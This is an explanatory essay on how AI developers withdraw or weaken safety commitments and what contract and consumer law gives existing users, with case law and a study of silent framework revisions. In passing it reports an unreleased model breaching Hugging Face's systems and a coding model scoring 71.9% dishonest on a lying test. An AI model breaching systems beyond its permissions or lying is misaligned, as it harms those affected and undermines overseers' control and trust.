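# What AI developers owe existing users when they withdraw safety commitments

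## The safety promises users receive and the ways they are withdrawn

AI developers make public promises about which dangerous abilities they will test for, how a chatbot will respond to a person in distress, what they will do with the text people type into it, and when they would hold a model back. Each of these promises is a safety commitment, meaning a public or contractual statement by a developer that it will keep a safeguard, limit or protective practice in place.

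Developers sometimes roll back their safety promises. A rollback removes or loosens a safety commitment, makes it conditional, or takes away a safeguard already on offer. This raises a particular problem for existing users, meaning the people and businesses who were using or paying for the system before the change took effect. New users can read the new terms before deciding whether to accept them, but existing users decided under the old terms and may since have paid in advance, had private conversations with the system or built a business on it.

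Contract law, consumer protection law and a few new statutes on the most capable ("frontier") AI models each cover only part of what developers owe users when they withdraw safety promises. Pension law offers a useful comparison because courts have long dealt with employers who cut promised benefits. What the developer owes a user depends first on the kind of promise and on how the developer changed or withdrew it.

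### Four kinds of promise

The most elaborate promises are in frontier safety frameworks, policies that explain how a developer tests its most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. All twelve policies allow for updates, so a careful reader would not take the text as permanent.

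OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risk. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. The framework covers only severe harms, which OpenAI defines as those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It does not cover a chatbot giving bad advice to someone in a mental health crisis, a sort of harm OpenAI deals with elsewhere. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since the summer of 2026, when one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

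Other promises concern how the product behaves, such as which requests it refuses, how it responds when a user mentions suicide, and whether it admits children. US states have begun to sue AI companies over such safeguards. Anthropic made a promise of this kind in June 2026, after releasing a model, Fable 5, with hidden safeguards that downgraded certain requests. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the criticism that led the company to change course. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to a different model, Opus 4.8. "You will see this every time it happens," the company wrote in a statement that Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduced. The promise is very definite but hard to check, because users cannot easily tell when a notice should have appeared but did not.

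Users also receive promises about data and privacy. On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says that under its terms of service customers keep their rights in what they type and own what the model produces. It also says that it treats their content as confidential and that they can opt out of model training in their account settings. An opt-out is weaker than a promise never to train on anyone's chats, since it protects only the people who find the setting.

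Business customers can negotiate stronger protections. Signed agreements rarely become public, so good examples are scarce, but businesses commonly seek "zero data retention", under which the developer does not store the content a customer sends. Anthropic uses this setting, where eligible, when outside organisations evaluate its models. Anthropic's requirements for its own suppliers are another example of what a negotiated clause can look like. Suppliers that store or process its data must accept extra contractual security terms, including a documented security programme, independent audits and recognised certifications. Ordinary subscribers get no comparable protections and must accept the standard terms to use the service.

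### Users, governments and the public

Most of the famous safety promises were not made to users. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* to the US government, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They agreed to have people test their models by trying to make them misbehave, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to publish reports on significant new models. Users benefit from these measures in the same way as everyone else. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so a company that stopped then would be doing what it had said it would do.

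Safety frameworks mostly address the public at large. OpenAI wrote that its framework needs accountability so that the public, governments and its industry peers can trust the company to follow it, but it did not mention customers separately. Some developers now keep one document for voluntary commitments and another for legal compliance. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary safety policy, and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's frontier-AI law and other legal requirements. OpenAI likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework for its regulatory obligations. Rolling back a commitment in the voluntary document can therefore have quite different legal consequences from rolling it back in the compliance document, even where the wording is nearly identical.

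Terms of service are different again, because they are an agreement between the developer and the person who clicks "accept". Statements on a sales page are arguably commitments to that person too, since their whole purpose is to get that person to subscribe.

Some published documents are hardly promises. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave, which reads as an aim. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported the company's admission in October 2026 that current models do not yet fully reflect it. Statements of current practice are harder to classify. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now monitors frontier models "across most internal and external deployment settings". A reader could take that as a commitment to continue or as a description of its practice that November.

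### How developers withdraw a promise

The simplest way to withdraw a safety promise is to delete it. OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement around the time it restructured into a for-profit company, as Gioino reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026). Often, though, a deletion leaves users with some other protection. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, from the dangers it tracks under its framework. This ended its promise to test for persuasion before release, but OpenAI said it would still address the problem through usage rules and by investigating misuse.

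Developers can weaken a safety promise without removing it. Google DeepMind used to define one danger threshold as AI research "substantially accelerating" from 2020–2024 rates, with a doubling as its example. The later version refers only to "historical rates", so outsiders no longer have a number or a dated baseline to check. xAI gave itself more discretion by changing "would" in its February 2025 framework to "may" in several places in the August version, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the published policies. Developers can also narrow what a promise covers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall to see the company update its framework in 2025, but complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models with some further training). Goldman and Kahn reported his criticism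 in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

A developer can also make a promise conditional on its rivals. Under the 2025 framework, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back up that claim. Critics saw the clause as the start of a race to the bottom. The conditions are substantive, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. The clause was a rollback for people who subscribed before April 2025, but not for later subscribers, whose promise already included the exception.

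Finally, a developer can leave the promise standing and fail to keep it. This is the only one of the four that is a plain breach. Deleting, loosening and adding conditions all change the rule, and the developer may have been entitled to change it. A developer that ignores a rule still in force cannot make that argument. (It follows that a company which expects to miss a commitment does better to amend it first, which is not a wonderful incentive.)

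Whether a developer has broken a promise can itself be disputed. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that developers were launching models well before, or entirely without, the documentation they had promised. One example was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The White House commitments to publish reports cover only models more powerful overall than the company's current best, so OpenAI had a reasonable defense under that wording. Bogen objected that companies had been using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse.

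*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and if these count as changes too, the share falls to a little under half. Many of the changes were silent, meaning that the developer's own account of the new version did not identify them. The silent share is 64% if the account has to show which way a commitment moved, and 30% if a mention of the general subject is enough. Language models did most of the coding and no human other than Zhu checked it, so I trust the direction of these figures more than their exact size.

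In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near stated danger thresholds. Anthropic had given up its unilateral pause commitment that February. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute campaigns on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries.

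### Contract, exchange and reliance

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. One side makes an offer and the other accepts it. In legal systems descended from English law, including almost all of the United States, each side must also give or promise something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. French and German law do not require this. Under the English rule, a man who offers to mow his neighbour's lawn for free and then doesn't do it has behaved badly, but he owes nothing legally. If the neighbour had promised him $30 for the job, there would be a contract.

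Requiring an exchange leaves people and companies free to announce plans, which many would stop doing if every announcement were binding. An exchange is also decent evidence that both sides took the promise seriously, and the price gives a court some idea of what the promise was worth. Similarly, a developer that could never revise its safety framework would have good reason to publish a vaguer one, or none. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* allows that some revisions may reflect learning that the original commitment was badly calibrated. Unless the developer explains the change, though, outsiders struggle to tell whether it learned something or is retreating from the commitment.

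A paying subscriber clearly exchanges money for a service, but it is harder to tell whether a safety statement was part of what she paid for. There is a good case that it was if it appeared in the agreement she accepted at sign-up, and a much weaker one if it appeared only in a policy document she never opened.

Under a rule called promissory estoppel, courts can sometimes enforce a promise made without an exchange if someone relied on it, meaning they acted on it in a way that leaves them worse off if it is withdrawn. Suppose someone moving house cancels a van rental and loses the deposit because a friend promised to lend his van, and the friend then changes his mind. A court may hold the friend to his word, or make him cover the loss, if the reliance was reasonable and injustice would follow otherwise. Similarly, a parent who switches from one paid chatbot to another because of its published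 crisis protections has relied on them, but merely reading them and feeling reassured would not count as reliance.

### An invented subscriber

Suppose a woman pays $240 on 1 January for a year's subscription to a chatbot. The developer has said that conversations about a personal crisis always go to a more cautious model, and that it never uses chats for training. On 1 July it withdraws both promises, with six months of her subscription, worth $120, remaining. Withdrawing the crisis promise affects only her future conversations, but the developer already holds six months of chats she wrote while the training promise stood.

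A developer may still owe a user something even if she has no contract with it, because consumer law and the frontier-AI statutes do not depend on one.

1. What did the developer promise, in which words, where, and to whom?
2. Does the promise bind it, either as a contract or because she relied on it?
3. What had she already earned by 1 July, and what would she have earned only by continuing on the old terms?
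4. Did the statements, or the way the developer withdrew them, mislead her?
5. Does any statute or regulator's agreement govern the change?
6. Did the developer make the change properly, with notice and a real chance to leave?
7. What can she recover, and what can only a regulator pursue?

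## Establishing what was promised, to whom, and what changed

A user who wants to hold a developer to a safety promise needs the wording in effect on the day she paid. The developer's website usually shows only the current version, which may be the one she is complaining about. The subscriber who paid $240 on 1 January has to find the crisis promise and the training promise as they read on that date, the text that replaced them on 1 July, and anything the developer published in between.

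### Collecting the dated versions

For public documents, the method in Zhu's study of safety frameworks is a good model. Zhu listed the versions of each developer's framework using the developer's framework page and version history, then its announcements, and then the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Zhu used outside trackers to find candidates but never relied on them alone, and never inferred a version from a gap in the numbering. Zhu could not find three versions known to exist.

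A document's text can change while its version number stays the same. Developers replaced nine of the files in Zhu's collection without giving them a new label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as the spelling of a contributor's surname, but Meta narrowed the scope of its framework. By late March 2025 it had deleted the words that covered models matching the most capable ones, so the framework now covered only models that exceed them, and the document was still called version 1.1. Anyone who saves a copy should record its hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if a single character does.

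Companion documents belong in the collection too, because a promise removed from one may remain in another. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, states that it and the Preparedness Framework together describe the company's practices, and that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The record can also be incomplete. The changelog for Anthropic's compliance framework lists four versions, but the three earlier texts were no longer on Anthropic's portal when Zhu looked for them, so outsiders can read Anthropic's account of the changes but cannot check it.

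A developer does not change a promise by announcing that it is reconsidering it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that when OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026, it explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated back to 2023. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged its new model against the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. Anyone who subscribed during those two weeks did so while the April 2025 version was in force.

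Product promises are harder to collect than frameworks because they are spread across terms of service, privacy policies, help pages, sales pages, sign-up emails and settings screens. No public archive captures the emails or settings screens, so a subscriber's own screenshots may be the best evidence available.

### Comparing the texts

Software can mark every difference between two versions of a document in seconds, but it can't identify which differences matter. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its statement of how its models should behave, and the blogger thezvi worked through a marked-up comparison in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The blogger thought that most of the line edits were improvements and that the new document was much like the old one. One exception was that OpenAI moved a rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the top level of its hierarchy to the "user"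 level, where users can override it. OpenAI's changelog mentioned this change. It also described the removal of the "love humanity" and "be curious" sections as deleting style guidance, which the blogger thought understated their importance.

Zhu broke each document into individual commitments to separate the edits that matter from the rest. For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu looked for the passage in the later version that governs the same thing, and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. Zhu then reread the later version for commitments that had no counterpart in the earlier one. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened and flagged it as mixed.

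Zhu treated a change as material if it altered at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds the developer, what the developer will disclose, and what happens after a bad result. If a developer promises to test for several dangers "including" a named one, dropping that name is a material change, because the developer had guaranteed to cover it. Dropping a name introduced by "for example" would leave the commitment unchanged. Lawyers would not always read "including" so strictly, but the distinction works well for spotting changes that deserve a second look.

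Removals are the easiest changes to miss, since nothing in the new text marks them. In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for its model releases. The 2025 version has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not include this change among the twelve items in its changelog.

Each entry in the list needs the promise's exact words, document, date and audience, and whatever replaced it. The subscriber's list would have two entries, one for the training promise and one for the crisis promise. If the first came from the terms she accepted and the second from a blog post about child safety, their legal positions are quite different, even if the wording is similar.

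### From "must" to "may"

Developers make commitments of very different strengths, often within a single document. OpenAI used nearly the whole range in its April 2025 framework, the source of all the sentences in this table.

| Strength | OpenAI's wording | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" | Systems that reach the High threshold "are required to have robust and effective safeguards" before deployment | Firm |
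| "Will" | "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards" | Firm |
| Present tense | "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until" the risks are sufficiently small | Firm |
| "Aim to", "expect to" | "we aim to ensure that the most severe risks receive attention" | Aspirational |
| "May" | "we may decide to monitor it as a Tracked Category" | Discretion, not a promise |

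Zhu gave statements of present practice the highest rank, the same as "must", because policies ordinarily state standing rules in the present tense. That seems right for a policy, but less so for a blog post. In its November 2026 post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI also wrote that it believes the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access. This is an opinion about good practice rather than a standing rule.

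A commitment can be both firm and conditional. A developer that promises to act if a model reaches a threshold is fully bound once the model reaches it, but not before. It therefore matters who decides whether the condition is met. Under OpenAI's framework, when a model reaches a Critical threshold, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is a strong requirement, but OpenAI ends the halt by writing the specification itself. The crisis promise made to the subscriber also has a condition, which is that she has a conversation about a personal crisis. Her own messages go a long way towards meeting it, although the developer's software still has to recognise them.

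A firmly worded promise can also be vague about what it promises. OpenAI promised safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise risk, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic discussing the level of assurance OpenAI had offered concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The scale is most useful for showing movement. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through adversarial testing and new threat models. That September it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Over roughly the same period xAI went from promising to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies to saying that it may notify them. A developer can also leave the verb alone and change the consequence. Meta's instruction for a model at its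 "high" risk threshold used to be "Do not release", and in April 2026 became "Deploy with mitigations". (Meta's changelog stated this one plainly.)

### When the words have two readings

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classified as High in cybersecurity. Before such models are used on a large scale inside the company, its framework requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Deep in its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that can also act on their own over long periods. Gallagher described the dispute in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that tracks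 changes to AI companies' policies. Two outside readers, including Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework, whose table of thresholds mentions long-range autonomy in the column explaining the cybersecurity risk. But the column listing the required safeguards does not mention it, and a reader would naturally look there to find out what OpenAI had to do.

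When a contract term has two reasonable meanings, courts prefer the one less favourable to the party who wrote it, on the theory that the drafter could have been clearer and should not benefit from being vague. American courts usually treat this rule as a last resort, after considering the rest of the agreement and how the parties behaved. The rule carries more weight in standard-form contracts, which one side writes and the other can only accept. Under UK and EU legislation, consumers get the most favourable reading of an unclear written term. If OpenAI's table were a term in a customer's contract, the stricter reading would probably win, but few if any customers have such a contract.

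US consumer law judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on an ordinary person reading it reasonably. If it leaves two impressions and one is false, the company is answerable for the false one. Under this test, where words appear matters as much as what they mean. Near the start of the GPT-5.3-Codex report, OpenAI wrote that it was activating the associated safeguards, but it did not qualify this until page 29, which many people who read the first statement would never have reached.

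The two approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose the subscriber's developer wrote "We never train on your chats" in large type on its sales page, but its terms made an exception for any chat that the user rates with a thumbs-up. A court applying contract law would read the agreement as a whole, find that the specific exception qualifies the general statement, and see no ambiguity to interpret against the developer. A consumer regulator could still find that the headline misled the subscriber. The regulator's approach can also protect users less, since a strong promise in a footnote may be a valid contract term but leave no impression on anyone.

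Disputes over scope are at least as common as disputes over meaning. In August 2025 xAI committed to deploying only models that were dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. A week later it released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. Gallagher writes that xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The commitment referred to "system deployment" and made no exception for coding, so neither the drafter rule nor an ordinary reader's interpretation would help xAI much. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general statement about whether risks are acceptable, and it did not publish an explanation for the change.

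### Reservation clauses and conditions about rivals

A reservation clause lets the promisor amend or end the promise. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "will continue to use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework, committing itself to having a framework while warning that the contents will change. Readers can expect OpenAI to follow the current version until it issues another, but they cannot reasonably expect any particular safeguard to last unless OpenAI said elsewhere that it would. Reservation clauses therefore mainly weaken promises about the future, and have much less effect on promises about what the developer is doing today or has done with data it already holds.

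A developer's power to amend its commitments can be narrow or nearly unlimited. If it promises ninety days' notice before any change, users have at least a firm promise that the current commitments will hold for those ninety days. Users have little more than a description of current practices if the developer may change anything at any time without notice.

A promise that depends on what rivals do works differently, because it can weaken without being amended. In its April 2025 announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements", subject to the conditions already described. Readers could previously work out what OpenAI had promised from its own model and safeguards, but after this clause they also had to know what the least careful of its serious competitors was doing.

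Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 20. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 21 and still meet the requirement to stay more protective than the rival. It would also have to meet a separate requirement that the adjustment not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI could argue that relaxing its safeguards adds little risk because anyone it turned away would use the rival's model. That argument is decent if the rival's model really is as capable and as easy to get, but much weaker if that model costs more, does less, or disappears from the market a month later.

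Zhu coded OpenAI's clause as an announced weakening because the company's changelog stated it. Other developers have also tied their standards to those of competitors. Google DeepMind introduced a provision in September 2025 that lets it weigh the extra risk from its model relative to competitors' when deciding on deployment, and Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. If several developers measure themselves against one another, any one that weakens its safeguards lowers the standard for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful developer while its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards. Both points seem partly correct, and which matters more depends on whether the developers coordinate.

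Press accounts are no substitute for the text of the commitment here. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. This is a fair warning about where the clause could lead, but it omits the conditions, so a user who relied on it would misunderstand the promise.

### How much developers disclose when they revise

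Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and checked how clearly developers had announced the changes in their own accounts of each revision (a changelog, a marked-up copy or an announcement). Zhu counted a change as announced if someone who read only the developer's account would know that the commitment, or an identifiable class containing it, had changed and in which direction. A change was partially announced if the account named the subject but not the direction. For example, Microsoft's changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework, which went from a review every six months to one every twelve.

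Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account, and these contained 392 material changes, including new commitments. The strict rate of silent changes, which counts partial announcements as silent, is 64% (252 changes), and the lenient rate, which does not, is 30% (118). Partial announcements, like Microsoft's, tell the reader which subject changed but not how. Zhu left the other four pairs, all xAI's, out of these rates because xAI had published no account of any of its revisions, so the 64% excludes the company that explained the least.

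The result depends on whether one counts single commitments or whole sections. A changelog that describes changes by theme will miss more of them when each commitment is counted separately. Counting by section lowers the strict figure to 49% and the lenient one to 20%. Long accounts were not much better than short ones. Developers who listed more separate items tended to leave less out, although eight pairs are too few to establish this. A full marked-up copy discloses everything in a sense, but readers must still work out which edits matter.

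No single company accounts for the tendency to weaken commitments, as the 75% share stays between 67% and 78% whichever company Zhu leaves out. Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict test, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54), and the silent share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight pairs.

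On the lenient test the gap nearly disappears, at 33% against 30%. So developers mention the subject of a commitment about as often when they weaken it as when they strengthen it, but they are less likely to say that it got weaker. This could be deliberate, or it could happen because the people who write changelogs are proud of what they have added and describe that best. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The effect on a user is much the same either way, since she reads that the developer has "refined" its approach to her promise and has no reason to look further.

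The weak point of the study is its reliance on language models for the coding. All of them were versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies under study, and Zhu, the only human judge, had also designed the rules and held the hypothesis. The models agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went. On whether a developer had announced it, agreement between Zhu's codes and two further models was 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. One round of re-examination cut the lenient rate from 53% to about 30%, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. The lenient figure is therefore uncertain, but the finding that most revisions weaken existing commitments is much more reliable because it hardly depends on the disputed codes. Zhu had no comparison group, so we don't know whether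 two-thirds is unusual for corporate policies in general.

### Changed text and changed practice

SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It gave lower marks to discretionary wording such as "we may consider" than to firm commitments. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. SaferAI deliberately used a demanding benchmark, borrowed from industries like aviation and nuclear power. But a developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

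Two developers, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working, and both loosened commitments without clear justification. xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal oversight councils with "appropriate governance function", and replaced a list of the evidence it would monitor after release with the phrase "post-market monitoring". SaferAI cautioned that a developer may strengthen its internal processes while simplifying the public document, or do the reverse. California and the EU now require developers to explain framework changes, and these explanations should help outsiders tell which has happened.

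Developers' practice has sometimes fallen short of their written commitments and sometimes exceeded them. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, while its commitment to share its evaluations remained in place. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring in the summer of 2026 while its April 2025 framework was still in place, so a user comparing only the documents would have missed the improvement. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the stronger monitoring at about 20%.

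The change of wording on 1 July is evidence about what happened to the subscriber's conversations, but not proof. The developer may have kept routing crisis conversations to the cautious model after it stopped promising to. Or it may have stopped in May and updated the page only in July, in which case it broke a promise still in force for about two months. Release notes, test results and the system's behaviour on particular dates can help show which happened, though the developer usually has the best records.

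## Whether the promise binds the developer as a contract

The subscriber could make four arguments that contract law holds the developer to its safety promises. She could argue that the promise is a term of the agreement she accepted, that it is in a separate policy the agreement makes part of the contract, or that it was a public offer she accepted by using the service. If those arguments fail, she could argue that she relied on the promise to her detriment. Suppose the developer put the training promise in its terms of service and the crisis promise in a blog post about child safety.

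Whether the promise is binding depends largely on the developer's terms of service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to US consumers, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover the subscription versions of its chatbot, Claude, and Google (2026) has one set of terms for nearly all its consumer services. All three companies chose California law, so California cases matter most.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
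|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the terms | 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm the user, other changes on posting | At its discretion; continued use after posting or other notice counts as agreement | Reasonable notice of material changes, except for new features and urgent cases |
| Changing the service | Notice promised only before discontinuing it | At any time, without notice | Reasonable notice of material changes that hurt users, except in urgent cases |
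| Disclaimer | "As is", with no warranty that content will be secure | "As is", with no warranty of security or privacy | "As is", unless service-specific terms provide otherwise |
| Documents in the contract | Service Terms, but not the Privacy Policy; earlier agreements lapse | Acceptable Use Policy and other terms expressly included | Service-specific terms; no entire-agreement clause, but Google accepts liability only for breaching these documents |

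### Promises written into the terms

A promise in the terms themselves is the easiest to enforce. Anthropic's opt-out from model training is one example, and OpenAI's terms contain a similar one. A user who pays and opts out has a contractual promise about her data, and a developer that trained on her chats anyway would breach it.

The exceptions can remove much of the opt-out's protection. Anthropic will still train on an opted-out user's conversation if she rates a reply or if its systems flag the conversation for safety review. Conversations about personal crises seem more likely than most to be flagged, so the protection may be weakest for the text users would most like to keep private.

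The three companies promise far less about how their systems will behave. They forbid users to bypass protective measures but do not promise to keep those measures in place. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which govern software developers' access to its models, come closer by stating that the services "include safety features to block harmful content". A customer could argue that this is a term of the contract. Google would answer that the sentence introduces a ban on bypassing the features and sets no standard for how well they work or how long they will last.

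The checkout page is a better place to look for a contractual promise. Under Anthropic's terms, the order process will describe a subscription's features. If the subscriber's developer used the same clause and advertised crisis routing at checkout, she could plausibly argue that it was part of what she bought. But Anthropic also reserves the power to change features and does not guarantee that any particular one will remain available. It does promise not to change the fee during a term the user has already paid for. Under such terms, a subscriber who paid for a year would have a fixed price but no guarantee of keeping crisis routing.

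The "as is" disclaimers would weaken a claim about crisis routing more than one about the training promise. They disclaim warranties, which are assurances about a product's quality, whereas a promise not to train on someone's chats concerns the developer's own conduct. Courts also tend to prefer a specific promise to a general disclaimer when the two conflict. If the routing software failed to recognise one of the subscriber's messages, the developer could fairly reply that it never guaranteed perfect performance, but that reply is weaker if the developer switched the routing off.

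### How far an amendment clause reaches

The training promise therefore binds the developer, but the developer will cite its power to amend the terms. Courts have limited that power in three ways that matter here, mostly in disputes over clauses that require customers to use private arbitration instead of court.

In *Badie v. Bank of America* (Phelan, 1998), a California appeals court considered a bank that had added an arbitration clause to its customers' existing accounts. From June 1992 the bank sent half-page notices with monthly statements. Under the notices, customers who kept using their accounts would accept the clause for "all past and future transactions". Most versions of the bank's card agreement let it "change any term, condition, service or feature" at any time, and the trial court decided that this allowed the bank to add the clause.

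The appeals court disagreed. It read the change-of-terms clause as covering only the kinds of subject that the original agreements addressed, and those agreements had not dealt with how to resolve disputes. Customers who accepted the clause could not have expected the bank to use it to take away their right to a jury. The court also relied on the duty of good faith that California law implies in every contract, which stops a party from using a discretionary power to defeat the other side's reasonable expectations. The customers' lawyer estimated that the decision affected 12.4 million people, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Court Rules B of A Clause Unenforceable* (1998).

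The court distinguished an earlier case in which a bank changed the size of a fee. Customers knew that the bank charged fees and might change them, but a new way of resolving disputes was a different kind of term. Casemine's *Strict Standards for Unilateral Contract Modifications*, a commentary on the decision, also treats the clause's scope as crucial to which changes it permits.

This helps the subscriber less than she might hope, because her developer's terms already covered training and she could hardly be surprised that those terms might change. She would have a much better argument if the developer used its amendment clause to start selling her conversations to advertisers, a subject the terms had never mentioned.

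Customers also need to know about a change before they can agree to it. In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), Joe Douglas had bought long-distance telephone service from AOL, which sold the business to Talk America. Talk America posted a revised contract online with extra charges, an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions. Douglas paid automatically by credit card, had no reason to visit the website, and kept using the service for four years. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that customers have no duty to check a website periodically for new terms, because Douglas would have had to check the contract every day and compare it word by word with his own. It treated a revised contract as only an offer, which customers can accept through continued use only after proper notice.

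Eric Goldman pointed out in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendment Without Notice* that the Ninth Circuit had not made clear whether customers could agree at the outset to changes made by posting. Anthropic's terms require this agreement, since using the service after Anthropic posts new terms counts as acceptance. The Ninth Circuit came close to an answer in *Stover v. Experian Holdings* (2020). The customer had accepted a change-of-terms clause, and the court held that her later visit to the website did not bind the parties to new terms she had no notice of. Unusually, the customer wanted the new terms to apply. A posting clause alone therefore looks like an unreliable way to amend a California consumer contract. Emailing customers about the change is much safer, and developers do this. According to its *Learn more about our updated Terms of Service* (2026), Google emailed users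 in June 2026, 38 days before its current terms took effect. The changes for users outside Europe included new disclaimers about AI outputs.

A power to amend can also be so broad that the original promise is illusory, meaning that it never bound the party who made it. In *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc* (Lynn, 2009), customers of a film-rental service complained that it had passed their rental choices to Facebook, and Blockbuster tried to move the case to arbitration. Lynn, a federal judge in Texas, found that Blockbuster could change any of its terms at any time, as long as it posted the change first. Because Blockbuster could drop its own promise to arbitrate whenever it liked, the customers did not have to keep theirs. LexPlug's *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc*, a summary for law students, adds that the terms lacked a savings clause, which would have kept later changes from applying to disputes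 that had already arisen. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Arbitration Clause Rendered Illusory and Unenforceable by Unilateral Amendment Clause* (2024) describes a federal court in Virginia reaching the same result for an online retailer that could change its terms without notice.

On appeal, Blockbuster's lawyers argued in their *Appellants Brief* that the judge had misread Texas law. They presented the case as a question of whether businesses can make enforceable online agreements and still modify them. Their concern was reasonable, since a company with millions of customers can't negotiate each update separately. But a company can keep the ability to modify its terms by giving notice and not applying the changes to past disputes.

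*Harris* is an awkward precedent for a subscriber who wants to enforce a safety promise, because the customers in that case wanted the term to be illusory so that they could escape it. If the developer could drop the training promise at any moment without notice, a court that followed *Harris* might conclude that the developer had promised her nothing. She does better under the California approach, in which the court preserves the promise by reading limits into the developer's power to change it.

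Notice is the most useful of those limits, but its value depends on what the developer has changed. OpenAI's 30-day rule applies to changes "to these Terms" that materially harm the user, which would include withdrawing a promise not to train on chats. Switching off crisis routing would change the service but might not change the terms, and OpenAI promises no particular notice for that. Google promises reasonable notice of material changes to the service that hurt users, except in urgent cases.

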